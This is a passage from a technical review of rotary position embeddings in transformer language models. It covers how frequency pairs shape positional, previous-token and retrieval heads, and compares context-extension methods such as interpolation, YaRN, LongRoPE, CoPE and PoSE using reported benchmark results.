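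Arrow length is only an upper limit on a pair's influence. Two long arrows at right angles add nothing to the score, and a contribution that is the same for every key cancels out in the softmax. Wu and colleagues avoid the first problem by measuring what each frequency adds to the score. They too find that models rely mostly on slow pairs. This preference emerges during training and then stays the same from prompt to prompt.

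Which frequencies count as slow also depends on the length of the text. *AdaRoPE* (2026) trained a single attention head on an artificial retrieval problem. The head used only a narrow band of frequencies, and the useful band depended on the size of the window it had to search.

### How a head finds the previous token

Two heads in Gemma's first layer have unusually long arrows in the fastest pairs. One gives almost all its weight to the current token and the other to the token just before it, whatever those tokens are. Heads that attend by position in this way are called positional heads. Barbero and colleagues found that long arrows in the fastest pairs were a consistent sign of them.

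They also showed how RoPE makes a previous-token head possible, using the kind of key from their proof that a score can peak at any chosen distance. Here the chosen distance is 1. The query matrix turns every token into the same query, and the key matrix turns every token into the matching key, so the content of the tokens drops out. The key has a head start of one token's worth of rotation, and a pair with frequency θ and arrows of length ℓ contributes

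ℓ² cos((Δ − 1)θ)

The head separates neighbouring tokens almost entirely with its fast pairs. For the previous token to score 5 points above the current one, which gives it about 150 times the weight, ℓ²(1 − cos θ) must equal 5. At a frequency of 1 radian per token, arrows of length 3.3 are enough. At 0.001 radians per token, they must be longer than 3,000. One fast pair is not enough, because at distance 7 it has turned 6 radians past the match, almost a full circle, and its cosine is back at 0.96. The head needs several fast pairs that complete their circles at different distances.

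Gemma's previous-token head follows this recipe only roughly. In the first seven tokens of a sample text, the score for the previous token reaches between 18 and 45 percent of the maximum that the lengths of the query and key allow, compared with about 70 to 90 percent for heads that attend to the current token. Barbero and colleagues expected a gap, since a previous-token head has to learn a different rotation for every pair. The match is still good enough, because the previous token scores at least 10 points above the current one, which gives it more than 20,000 times the weight after the softmax.

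*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) finds similar heads in Llama and in the Pythia models. Their scores peak at a distance of one token and oscillate beyond it. In Llama, the part of the score that depends on direction is concentrated in the fast pairs. The paper notes that this evidence is correlational.

A single head without rotation cannot always attend mainly to the previous token. Suppose a text consists of an opening marker followed by the same word twice. At the second copy of the word, the previous and current tokens have identical keys and therefore identical scores, so neither can receive more than half the weight. This argument covers heads whose vectors depend only on the tokens themselves, as in the first layer, which is where Gemma has its previous-token head. Later layers of a NoPE model can pick up some order from the causal mask, and Barbero and colleagues do not claim that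 several heads together could never produce the pattern.

### A head that uses content and place together

Another head in Gemma attends to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, as it is for the "m" in "I'm". Otherwise it attends to the marker at the start of the text, which works as an attention sink. An apostrophe in that position scores about 7, the start marker about 2, and all other tokens between 0 and −12.

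Barbero and colleagues find that the fast pairs detect an apostrophe one place back, while the default to the opening marker comes from one slow pair, with a frequency of about 0.0002 radians per token. They report that in this slow pair nearly every token has the query (−4.1, 11.3) and the key (11.2, −3.5), whose dot product is about −85. The opening marker's key is (−2.5, 1.3), which gives about +25 with the same query. After the usual scaling, here a division by 16, the slow pair adds about 1.6 to the marker's score and subtracts about 5.3 from the scores of nearly all other tokens.

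These products hold at distance 0. Over Gemma's 8,000-token context the pair rotates by 1.64 radians, about a quarter of a circle, and Barbero and colleagues regard the mechanism as stable within that range. The table gives a more exact check, using their vectors in the score formula for a single pair, A cos θΔ + B sin θΔ, before the division by 16.

| Distance (tokens) | Contribution if the key is the opening marker | Contribution if the key is an ordinary token |
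|---|---|---|
| 0 | +25 | −85 |
| 4,000 | +34 | −140 |
| 8,000 | +21 | −106 |
| 16,384 | −29 | +108 |

The contributions of the opening marker and of ordinary tokens both have the right sign throughout the trained range. The marker's contribution turns negative at about 11,300 tokens and that of ordinary tokens turns positive at about 12,100, so both signs are wrong at twice the trained length. If the vectors stayed the same in a text of 16,384 tokens, the head would stop defaulting to the marker and favour ordinary words thousands of tokens back. Barbero and colleagues expected a failure of this kind from their theorem about single rotating pairs, and it led them to train models in which the slowest pairs do not rotate.

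### Testing whether a head follows places or tokens

Heads picked out by eye may not be typical. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a test that keeps the query fixed and shuffles the earlier tokens. A head behaves positionally on that text if the score at each position stays the same regardless of which token is there, and symbolically if each token keeps its score wherever it moves. Symbolic behaviour is close to what other researchers call semantic attention, or attention by content.

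A head can meet both conditions only if it gives every earlier token the same score. Urrutia and colleagues also prove an approximate version. The variance of the scores across the earlier tokens is at most the average squared change in score when a place receives a different token plus the average squared change when a token moves to a different place. A head that is nearly both positional and symbolic must therefore spread its attention almost evenly.

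The researchers applied the test to Gemma 2 2B and to four models of similar or smaller size from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 families. The prompt lists 256 people with their favourite colours and then asks about one of them. The researchers swapped pairs of list entries, recorded the average attention weight on each entry before and after, and scored how far the weights stayed in place or moved with the entries. They also scored each frequency separately, as if it were an attention head with a single pair of dimensions.

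In all five models, slow pairs behave symbolically and moderately fast pairs positionally. In Gemma 2 2B, positional behaviour is more common in early layers and symbolic behaviour in late layers. A head's label depends on the input. The same heads shift from symbolic towards positional scores as the question moves from the first entry in the list to the last.

The fastest pairs score high on both measures, so their attention is nearly uniform. This seems inconsistent with Gemma 7B's previous-token head, which depends on those pairs, probably because Urrutia and colleagues average the weights over whole entries. An entry such as "Alice likes the color Red" is about as long as one full turn of the fastest pair, so the average hides a preference for one exact token. The fastest pairs also have short arrows in most heads, which alone spreads attention evenly.

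According to the paper's abstract, limiting the frequencies available to a head controls the model's performance. The experiments behind this claim used toy transformers with one layer, one head and one frequency, trained on texts of 33 tokens. Some had to return the symbol at a given position, and others the number attached to a given symbol. Models with a low frequency failed the position task, and models with a high frequency failed the lookup task. The highest frequency, 0.19 radians per token, made one full turn over the whole text and would be a middling frequency in Gemma.

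Another task required the model to give the number attached to the most recent of several occurrences of a symbol. The task combines content and position, as the apostrophe head does. The model could not solve it with a single frequency but could with two, one of them zero. The pair of dimensions with zero frequency matched the symbol, and the other pair favoured nearer matches. The experiments show cause and effect, but in models far simpler than those in the swap test.

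### Removing slow and fast pairs from large models

Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, ran the corresponding intervention on retrieval heads in large models. Retrieval heads are the small group of heads that copy a needed fact from far back in the text. Chiang and Yogatama gave three models 20 documents and a question that only one document answered, and masked some of the 128 coordinates in the retrieval heads. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three placements of the right document.

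| Coordinates masked | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| 32 fastest | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 16 slowest | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| 32 slowest | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

Fast coordinates are almost useless for this task, as the geometry would suggest. When the answer may be at any distance, a fast pair may be at any angle, so no choice of query and key makes its contribution reliably positive. With the 16 slowest coordinates masked, Llama's accuracy fell from 60 to 14 percent when the answer was in the first document, farthest from the question, but did not fall when it was in the last, next to the question. Qwen's accuracy fell by about the same amount wherever the answer was.

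Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the experiment with better controls. He set coordinates to zero in the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo 2 7B and asked the model to recall a random passphrase hidden in 4,096 tokens of book text. Removing the 32 slowest coordinates cut recall from 100 to 18 percent, while removing 32 random ones left it at 98. Removing the 16 slowest from retrieval heads lowered recall by 11.5 points, while removing them from other heads in the same layers had no effect. The effect had the same direction in all five models he tested, but the evidence comes from one researcher and one easy task, mostly at 4,096 tokens.

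Bayram's results also suggest that size can be a poor guide to importance. He removed from each head the 16 coordinates with the largest corresponding weights in the query matrix, and recall stayed at 100 percent. Weight size is not the same as the vector length that Barbero and colleagues measured, though. These removal experiments are now stronger evidence for the role of slow pairs in retrieval than the original measurements.

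Other work supports the link between slow pairs and retrieval. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) removes one frequency at a time and finds that heads with a strong retrieval tendency depend on the slowest pairs, while the others often depend on a middle-to-slow band and on faster pairs. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses the slow pairs alone to choose which tokens a retrieval head should look at. *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examines models that developers had already extended to longer texts, and finds that extension worked better where long-range heads had moved more of their attention onto slow pairs. The paper calls these heads "Positional Heads", although they act more like retrieval heads.

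### Past the trained length

Measurements at ordinary lengths show what a model has learned, but the failure happens in longer texts. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) examined the outputs of each layer of a model both within and beyond the trained length. They averaged the output at each position over 32,000 texts. This removes most of the content and leaves a positional vector, which shows how the model represents that position.

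After the first layer, only about the first four tokens have distinctive positional vectors. A few layers later, every position has its own. Dong and colleagues tested where this positional information comes from by removing the part that varies with position from what the first tokens pass on through attention. In Llama 3 8B, perplexity rose from 6.7 to more than 1,000. When they did the same for about the 32nd to the 256th tokens, perplexity was 6.6. Later tokens therefore depend on the first few for positional information, and the model carries information about absolute position, as Peng and colleagues had suspected.

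At twice the trained length, the positional vectors of Llama 3 8B no longer resemble any from the trained range (cosine similarity 0.30), and perplexity exceeds 1,000. The opening tokens receive an attention score of 0.467 within the trained length, 0.1 between 1 and 1.5 times that length, and 0.005 between 1.5 and 2 times. Yi-9B, another rotary model, degrades in the same way but more slowly. The vectors of the apostrophe head predict the same loss of attention to the opening tokens in Gemma.

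This shows that the drift, the lost sink and the bad predictions occur together, but not which causes which. The most direct test used a NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters. When Dong and colleagues stretched its positional vectors to cover 4,096 tokens and inserted them at one early layer, perplexity at that length fell from over 1,000 to about 16, compared with 12 at the trained length of 2,048. In a RoPE model of the same size, slowing the rotation had a similar effect on the vectors without any direct edit to them. At 4,096 tokens, each position had approximately the vector that previously belonged to the position half as far into the text, and perplexity did not rise. Another variant could attend only to the latest 512 tokens in each layer, so it never attended across a distance it hadn't seen in training. Its perplexity stayed stable up to 8,192 tokens without any adjustment.

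### What slowing the rotation should do

These mechanisms allow fairly specific predictions about a model whose position indices are all divided by an extension factor s. The previous-token head's keys have a built-in offset of one token, so after the division the query and key arrows line up where Δ/s = 1. With s = 4, the head should attend to the fourth token back. It should also be less precise, because the fastest pair of dimensions now turns only a quarter of a radian between neighbouring tokens. That pair's contribution drops by 3 percent from the best match to the next token, compared with 46 percent before the division.

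Fine-tuning could repair this by changing the key matrix to give a smaller head start, which would point the head at the right token again, and by making the queries and keys longer, which would restore its precision. The product of their lengths in the fastest pair would have to grow about fifteenfold. YaRN avoids both problems by leaving the fast pairs at their original speed, and this is a stronger reason for doing so than the argument about absolute position.

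Slowing the slow pairs should do less harm. In the apostrophe head, dividing the indices by two raises the opening marker's contribution at 16,384 tokens from −29 to +20, so the head can attend to its sink again. At 8,000 tokens, where nothing was wrong, the contribution rises from 21 to 34. Content matching still works, but distant matches get the scores that nearer ones used to get.

Context extension is more likely to disrupt heads that need both content and position. A head that picks the latest of several matches relies on a small difference in score between nearer and farther matches. While the rotation angles are small, this difference shrinks with the square of the extension factor s, so at s = 4 it is a sixteenth of its original size. An extended model could then find the right name in a long document but return an outdated statement about it, an error that a test with a single hidden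 fact cannot detect.

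## Fine-tuning experiments that rescale the positions

To extend a trained model to longer texts, developers usually slow its rotation so that large distances in a long text produce angles that occurred in training. The methods differ mainly in how much they slow each dimension pair.

### Position interpolation

The method of Chen and colleagues, position interpolation, consists of one division. If L is the trained length and L′ the new length, the extension factor is s = L′/L, and the token at place m gets the position index

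m / s

A pair's angle is its frequency times the index, so dividing every index by s is equivalent to dividing every frequency by s. With s = 4, the frequencies in the head with four pairs fall from 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 to 0.25, 0.025, 0.0025 and 0.00025. A developer known as kaiokendev published the same idea in a blog post at about the same time. Peng and colleagues misprint the rule in their main text as s times m, which would speed up the rotation, but their appendix has the correct division.

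Chen and colleagues' theoretical bound compares unlike quantities, so the case for the method rests on their experiments.

### Changing the base

Interpolation slows the fast pairs as much as the slow ones, although longer texts give the fast pairs no new angles. A developer called bloc97 proposed an alternative, NTK-aware scaling, on Reddit. According to neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory, a theory of how networks learn, networks have trouble learning fine detail when their inputs lack fast-varying components, which interpolation removes.

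The method keeps the fastest pair at its original speed, slows the slowest pair by exactly s, and spreads the other pairs between these extremes. Changing the base does this in one step. The fastest pair has frequency 1 whatever the base. The slowest has frequency b^(−(d−2)/d), where d is the number of coordinates, so the new base b′ must satisfy

b′^((d−2)/d) = s · b^((d−2)/d), which gives b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

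For the head with four pairs, d is 8, so s = 4 gives a base of about 63,500 and frequencies of 1, 0.063, 0.0040 and 0.00025.

The base change does not slow every slow pair enough. In a LLaMA 7B head, 23 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn within 2,048 tokens. The fastest of these is pair 41, counting from 0. With s = 4, the base change slows it by a factor of only 2.5, so at a distance of about 5,000 tokens it starts to reach angles it did not reach in training, short of the target of 8,192. At the target, all 23 pairs except the slowest are past their trained range.

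Peng and colleagues measured the perplexity of LLaMA 7B on ten long mathematical documents, using this method without fine-tuning. The results fit the calculation fairly well. The original model has a perplexity of 4.05 on the same documents at 2,048 tokens.

| Extension factor | Target length (tokens) | Distance at which pair 41 reaches new angles | Perplexity at half the target | Perplexity at the target |
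|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 3,200 | 4.08 | 5.97 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 5,000 | 3.84 | over 10 |
| 8 | 16,384 | 7,900 | 4.24 | over 10 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 12,400 | 6.85 | over 10 |

In practice, developers therefore have to set s higher than the extension they want, and find the right value by trial.

### Scaling by parts and YaRN

Scaling by parts, also from bloc97, treats each pair according to the number of turns it completed within the trained length. Call this number r, which is L divided by the pair's wavelength. Two thresholds, α and β, decide what happens:

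- If r is below α, divide the frequency by s, as interpolation does.
- If r is above β, leave the frequency alone.
- Otherwise, blend the two: θ′ = (1 − γ) · θ/s + γ · θ, where γ = (r − α)/(β − α).

Peng and colleagues recommend α = 1 and β = 32 for the Llama models. In the head with four pairs and a trained length of 2,048, the pairs complete 326, 32.6, 3.3 and 0.33 turns. The two fastest pairs keep their frequencies, and the slowest slows by a factor of 4. For the remaining pair, γ is 2.26/31, or 0.073. Its new frequency is 0.927 × 0.0025 + 0.073 × 0.01, or about 0.0030. In LLaMA 7B, the rule keeps the frequencies of 17 pairs, divides those of 23 by s and blends those of 24. The 23 are the pairs that the base change does not slow enough.

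| Method, with s = 4 | Fastest pair | Second pair | Third pair | Slowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frequencies | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Interpolation | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |
| Base change | 1 | 0.063 | 0.0040 | 0.00025 |
| By parts, and YaRN | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0030 | 0.00025 |

YaRN adds one step to scaling by parts. It divides every attention score by a temperature t before the softmax, where

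√(1/t) = 0.1 ln s + 1

Programs multiply the query and the key by √(1/t) each, which has the same effect and adds no computation. For s = 4 this factor is 1.14, so scores are multiplied by 1.30. Original scores of 2, 1 and 0 then give weights of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A longer text puts more tokens into the softmax, which dilutes the weight of each one. Suppose one token matches the query and all the others score 0. If the number of other tokens quadruples, the match's score must rise by ln 4, or about 1.4, for the match to keep its weight. Multiplying the scores by 1.30 adds about 1.4 to a match that scores 4.7, but it adds too little to a weaker match and more than enough to a stronger one.

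Peng and colleagues found the temperature by experiment rather than deriving it from such an argument. They tried a range of values on LLaMA models without fine-tuning and fitted the formula to the values that gave the lowest perplexity. On 896 documents of 16,000 tokens, the best value was about the same across documents and across parts of a document. They report that the formula also works fairly well for Llama 2.

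### Dynamic scaling and searching for factors

With any of these methods, a model that uses a fixed s performs worse on short texts. LLaMA 7B with YaRN at s = 16 and no fine-tuning has a perplexity of 4.61 at 2,048 tokens, compared with 4.05 for the original model. Dynamic scaling recomputes s as the text grows, setting it to the current length divided by the trained length L, or to 1 if the text is no longer than L. With this rule, the model keeps its perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens and matches the fixed version's 3.45 at 32,768 tokens.

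The extra work comes during generation. A model that writes one token at a time normally stores the keys of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. When s changes, the rotation of every stored key changes too, so a program has to store the keys unrotated and rotate them again at each step. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists this conflict as the main drawback of the dynamic version of the base change.

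Other developers search for the frequencies. In *LongRoPE*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) aimed at more than 2 million tokens. Their method gives each pair its own factor between 1 and s, and leaves the first few tokens of the text on their original rotation. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method reduces to interpolation if every factor equals s and no tokens are exempt. Exempting the first tokens fits Dong and colleagues' finding that later tokens rely on them for positional information.

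Ding and colleagues' search tests sets of factors and keeps those with the lowest perplexity. According to *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM* (2025), the developer has to run it once for each model. *LongRoPE2* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates. The search is guided by "needle-driven" perplexity, which ties the choice of factors to retrieval. This is a sensible change, because Men and colleagues had found that perplexity barely changes with the base even when retrieval collapses.

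### Interpolation against direct fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues tested interpolation on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model by continuing its training on next-token prediction with longer texts and the new indices. For comparison, they fine-tuned some models on longer texts with the original indices, which they call direct fine-tuning. They trained the interpolated models for 1,000 steps and the directly fine-tuned ones for 10,000, with 64 or 128 texts per step.

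To measure how far back a model can retrieve information, the researchers hid a five-digit passkey at 32 evenly spaced distances from the end of a text and ran ten trials at each. They define the effective window as the greatest distance up to which the model retrieves the passkey in at least 20 percent of trials at every distance tested. The table gives their results for LLaMA 7B, with perplexity measured on books.

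| Version of LLaMA 7B | Steps | Perplexity at 2,048 tokens | Perplexity at 8,192 | Perplexity at 32,768 | Effective window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.20 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | – |
| Direct fine-tuning to 8,192 | 10,000 | 7.21 | 7.69 | – | 2,560 |
| Interpolation to 8,192 | 1,000 | 7.13 | 6.95 | – | 8,192 |
| Interpolation to 32,768 | 1,000 | 7.23 | 6.91 | 6.77 | 32,768 |

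Direct fine-tuning extended the effective window from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens in 10,000 steps. With interpolation, the window reached the full target in 200 steps, for every target up to 32,768 tokens. However, the 20 percent threshold is lenient, and the result was not quite stable. The 7B model with a target of 32,768 was at the target after 200 and 400 steps, fell back to 18,432 at 600 and recovered by 800.

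At 8,192 tokens, the directly fine-tuned model's perplexity is within 7 percent of the original model's at 2,048, so fine-tuning had fixed the collapse at longer lengths. But the model still could not retrieve a passkey from much beyond its old range, apparently because it had learned to keep distant tokens from harming its predictions but not to use them.

Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA 7B with interpolation has a perplexity of 16 at 8,192 tokens and 112 at 16,384. Both are poor, but the original model's perplexity is above 1,000 at both lengths. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, the interpolated model's perplexities fall to 7.12 and 7.05, slightly better than the original model's at 2,048 tokens.

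The gains from longer text are modest and do not always continue. On mathematical papers, the 7B model with a target of 32,768 tokens improved from 2.82 at 2,048 tokens to 2.24 at 16,384, then worsened to 2.48 at 32,768. On summaries of government reports, a 7B model extended to 16,384 tokens scored 60.0 for overlap of single words with the human summary, compared with 58.7 and 61.3 for two sizes of CoLT5, a model built for long inputs. For overlap of word pairs, the extended model scored 28.0, lower than both CoLT5 models, which scored 29.6 and 32.2.

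### Losses at the original length

Interpolation also squeezes the positions in short texts. In a model extended from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, adjacent tokens are a sixteenth of a step apart even in a single paragraph. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy with standard tests that fit within 2,048 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LLaMA 7B.

| Target length (tokens) | BoolQ | PIQA | RACE, middle school | WinoGrande |
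|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (original) | 76.1 | 78.9 | 55.7 | 69.6 |
| 8,192 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 53.8 | 69.0 |
| 16,384 | 69.8 | 77.6 | 53.3 | 67.8 |
| 32,768 | 64.7 | 77.2 | 50.1 | 66.9 |

The drop in score grows with the extension factor on every test. It is largest on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because BoolQ requires close attention to word order. Their explanation fits the loss of precision expected in previous-token heads, but they did not test it directly. Fine-tuning on RedPajama instead of the Pile, both large collections of web and other text, raised the BoolQ score at 8,192 tokens to 75.5 and removed most of the drop. They did not repeat this at 32,768 tokens, where the drop is four times as large.

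### Four methods with equal training

Peng and colleagues compared the methods by using each one to extend LLaMA 7B to 32,768 tokens, fine-tuning for 400 steps on books each time. The table gives perplexity on their ten mathematical documents and accuracy on MMLU and HellaSwag, multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense that don't require long texts.

| Method | Perplexity at 32,768 before fine-tuning | Perplexity at 32,768 after | Perplexity at 2,048 after | MMLU after | HellaSwag after |
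|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.05 | 35.7 | 77.8 |
| Interpolation | over 100 | 3.57 | 5.70 | 25.9 | 70.2 |
| Base change | over 10 | 8.49 | 4.39 | 27.7 | 73.9 |
| By parts | over 10 | 2.81 | 4.14 | 32.7 | 76.6 |
| YaRN | 3.45 | 2.77 | 4.19 | 30.0 | 77.2 |

Leaving the fast pairs unchanged helps preserve performance on short texts. Interpolation lowers the model's MMLU score by nearly ten points, while scaling by parts lowers it by three. Changing the base still fails at the full length after fine-tuning, as expected, since it leaves some pairs unslowed.

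Peng and colleagues conclude that YaRN outperforms every earlier method with or without fine-tuning, and has no downsides. Their results without fine-tuning support this, although a model can reach low perplexity there by behaving much as if the text had been cut short. With fine-tuning, YaRN and scaling by parts perform almost equally well, and scaling by parts does better on MMLU and at 2,048 tokens. Fine-tuning therefore seems able to produce the same effect as the temperature, since a model can learn to make its queries and keys longer, which sharpens its attention in the same way.

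The YaRN paper's claim that YaRN trains faster is only partly supported. When the context length of Llama 2 7B was doubled, YaRN reached a perplexity of 3.35 at 8,192 tokens after 400 steps, and an interpolated model reached 3.34 after 1,000. The paper does not report the interpolated model's perplexity at 400 steps, so it may have been just as good as YaRN's. At an extension factor of 16, where both models were trained for 400 steps, YaRN was ahead throughout.

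### Working beyond the fine-tuning texts

Some rescaled models work at lengths that neither their original training nor their fine-tuning covered. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2, which has a trained length of 4,096, with YaRN at s = 16, and fine-tuned it for 400 steps on texts of 65,536 tokens. They then raised s to 32 and continued for 200 steps on texts of the same length. The 7B models had these perplexities:

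| Extension factor | 8,192 tokens | 65,536 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.51 | 2.42 | over 10 |
| 32 | 3.56 | 2.45 | 2.37 |

Neither model was trained on texts longer than 65,536 tokens, but the model with s = 32 works at twice that length and the model with s = 16 does not. The extension factor explains the difference. With s = 32, a slow pair at a distance of 131,072 has the angle it had at a distance of 4,096 before the extension. Fine-tuning covered only half of that range, so the model's behaviour in the other half must come from its original training. With s = 16, the same distance corresponds to 8,192, which neither the original training nor fine-tuning covered. The model with s = 32 also found passkeys at up to 131,072 tokens with an average accuracy above 99 percent. Its perplexity improves only slightly over the last doubling, so there is less evidence that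 it makes much use of the extra text.

In *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 for 1,000 steps on texts of 4,096 tokens, the length it was originally trained on, and changed only the base. With bases above 600,000, perplexity on books stayed steady up to 100,000 tokens. The original base of 10,000 was the worst for extrapolation.

They explain the limit by the same reasoning as for the base change above. In Llama 2, 46 of the 64 pairs complete at least one turn within 4,096 tokens. A larger base slows all the pairs, and the model keeps working until the fastest of the remaining 18 has made a full turn. If β is the new base, the limit is

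2π · β^(46/64)

For a base of 1,000,000 this is about 129,000 tokens. A model with this base, fine-tuned on texts of 16,384 tokens, had a perplexity of 7.07 at 128,000 tokens, 77 at 256,000 and 1,756 at 512,000, so the prediction is close.

Smaller bases also helped, which is surprising because they speed up the rotation. With a base of 500, the slowest pair completes a turn in about 2,850 tokens, so training covers every angle of every pair and the model has no sharp length limit. Perplexity still rises from 9.5 at 128,000 tokens to 51 at 1 million, or from 9.1 to 19 with an extra adjustment to attention, so Liu and colleagues are too generous in describing this as extrapolation to almost 1 million tokens.

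The small base also lowers scores on short texts. After fine-tuning on texts of 16,384 tokens, Llama 2 7B scores 28.8 on MMLU with a base of 500, 41.8 with a base of 1,000,000 and 42.7 with the original base. Liu and colleagues' description of their models' results as comparable to the original's holds only for the large bases. Men and colleagues' theory could explain the drop, because a small base makes the match between similar tokens fade sooner.

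Liu and colleagues also removed the 36 coordinates of the 18 incomplete pairs before fine-tuning the model. It then worked beyond 20,000 tokens, much better than after the same fine-tuning with those coordinates kept. This is direct evidence that the incomplete pairs cause much of the failure.

### A comparison from 2026

In *CoPE*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared a now common recipe with two versions of it that stop or slow the slowest pairs. The recipe raises the base during training and applies YaRN only when the text exceeds the fine-tuning length. They raised the base of Llama 3 8B from 500,000 to 10 million and continued its training on 20 billion tokens, using texts of up to about 64,000 tokens. For longer texts, they used YaRN with a factor of 4 and no further training.

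The first variant, hard clipping, sets some of the lowest frequencies to zero. The second, which Li and colleagues call CoPE, multiplies the 20 lowest of the 64 frequencies by a weight that falls smoothly from 1 to 0, so only the slowest pair stops rotating. They argue that a sudden cut-off creates ripples in the attention score at long distances. Their results table includes a summarising task and a fact-recall task.

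| Task | Method | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Base change | 29.2 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| Summarising | Hard clipping | 25.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Summarising | CoPE | 29.8 | 30.9 | 27.9 | 32.4 |
| Recall | Base change | 99.8 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 26.1 |
| Recall | Hard clipping | 99.8 | 94.4 | 82.1 | 36.9 |
| Recall | CoPE | 99.6 | 97.9 | 76.0 | 34.0 |

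Models trained with the standard recipe recall facts almost perfectly at 64,000 tokens, but their summaries are already much worse than at 8,000, which supports the caution about retrieval tests. Recall also declines beyond 64,000 tokens, where the recipe relies on YaRN without further training.

CoPE does much better on summaries, but hard clipping does better on recall at the two longest lengths, which is difficult to reconcile with the argument about ripples. The comparison shows that how the slowest pairs are treated still affects results after training on 20 billion tokens. It does not rank all the methods, because Li and colleagues used a single model and did not include interpolation or LongRoPE.

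### Why adaptation is fast

A rescaled model starts fine-tuning close to a working model because its slow pairs, on which retrieval depends, receive angles that occurred in training. Heads that match content can therefore work across the longer text with their existing queries and keys. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie prove a version of this. If the useful distances in a longer text are s times those in the training texts, a frequency divided by s separates them exactly as well as the original frequency separated the training distances.

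They also show the reuse in a small model with two attention layers. They trained it on sequences of eight labelled items followed by a query, in which the answer was always the label of an item near the middle. At that length, the item was also a fixed number of places back from the query. When they doubled the sequence, the model still attended that number of places back. Applying interpolation with s = 2 stretched this distance without any new training, so the model's attention moved towards the middle. This helps if the task requires the item near the middle, but not if it requires the item a fixed number of places back.

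After rescaling, fine-tuning therefore mainly has to repair behaviour that should not stretch, such as attention to the previous token. Training on ordinary text corrects these errors quickly because almost every prediction depends on nearby words. Many fewer predictions depend on a fact thousands of tokens back. Direct fine-tuning has to teach long-distance attention from these rare cases, whereas rescaling supplies it at the start. This is an inference from how the methods work, but it would explain why 200 steps of fine-tuning with rescaling achieve more than 10,000 steps without it.

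The results with short fine-tuning texts support it, since the models succeeded at distances those texts could not have taught. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, likewise found that models extrapolate better when their attention patterns stay as they were at the trained length. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) reports that 100 training samples drawn from long conversations were enough to extend the chat version of Llama 2 7B to 16,384 tokens.

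The same account predicts losses wherever exact order matters, and the BoolQ scores show that 1,000 steps of fine-tuning do not recover all of them. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie tested this weakness on Llama 2 7B with long strings of unrelated sums. Adding more sums lengthens the text without changing the distances within each sum. With interpolation and no fine-tuning, the model could answer some sums beyond its trained length but became less accurate at every length. At 16,000 tokens, its perplexity on the digits of the answers was about 16, worse than the 10 it would get from random guessing.

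Exact order matters in some retrieval tasks too. Wu, Du and Peng tested 49 settings and found that retrieval tasks suffered mainly when scores changed too little between neighbouring positions, while reasoning tasks suffered mainly when the order of the scores changed with distance. Slowing the rotation further can therefore help reasoning tasks and harm retrieval tasks.

How quickly a model seems to adapt also depends on the test. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 steps at a length of 32,768 tokens, or about 0.8 billion tokens of text, which was enough for passkey retrieval. Li and colleagues trained on 25 times as much text, but the model trained with their standard recipe still summarised badly at 64,000 tokens. Zhong and colleagues found that longer training texts make attention less diffuse and improve extrapolation, so training on real long texts is still useful when positions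 are rescaled.

One way to limit the losses is to use different rotations for different text lengths. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with the original frequencies on short texts and the rescaled ones on long texts. After training on 10 billion tokens, they report an effective length of 128,000 tokens and more than 98.5 percent of the original performance on short texts. Meta's extension of the model used 80 times as many tokens and, by the same measure, did not reach that effective length.

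## Fine-tuning experiments that skip, randomise or pack the positions

Even with rescaling, developers usually fine-tune a model on texts as long as those they want it to handle, and this is the main difficulty in extending it. The model computes an attention score for every pair of tokens, and a text of 32,768 tokens has 256 times as many pairs as one of 2,048. Long documents are also scarce. But RoPE takes the distance between two tokens from their position indices, so a developer can fine-tune on short texts instead, numbering the tokens as if some of them were far apart.

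### Position skipping step by step

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *PoSE*, call their version of this positional skip-wise training. To extend a model from a trained length of 2,048 tokens to 8,192, it works as follows:

1. Take 2,048 tokens of text and cut them at a random place into two chunks.
2. Number the first chunk from 0, as usual.
3. Draw a random whole number u between 0 and 6,144, the target length minus the trained length, and add it to every index in the second chunk.
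4. Rescale, for instance by dividing all the indices by 4.
5. Train on next-token prediction, with a new cut and a new u for every text.

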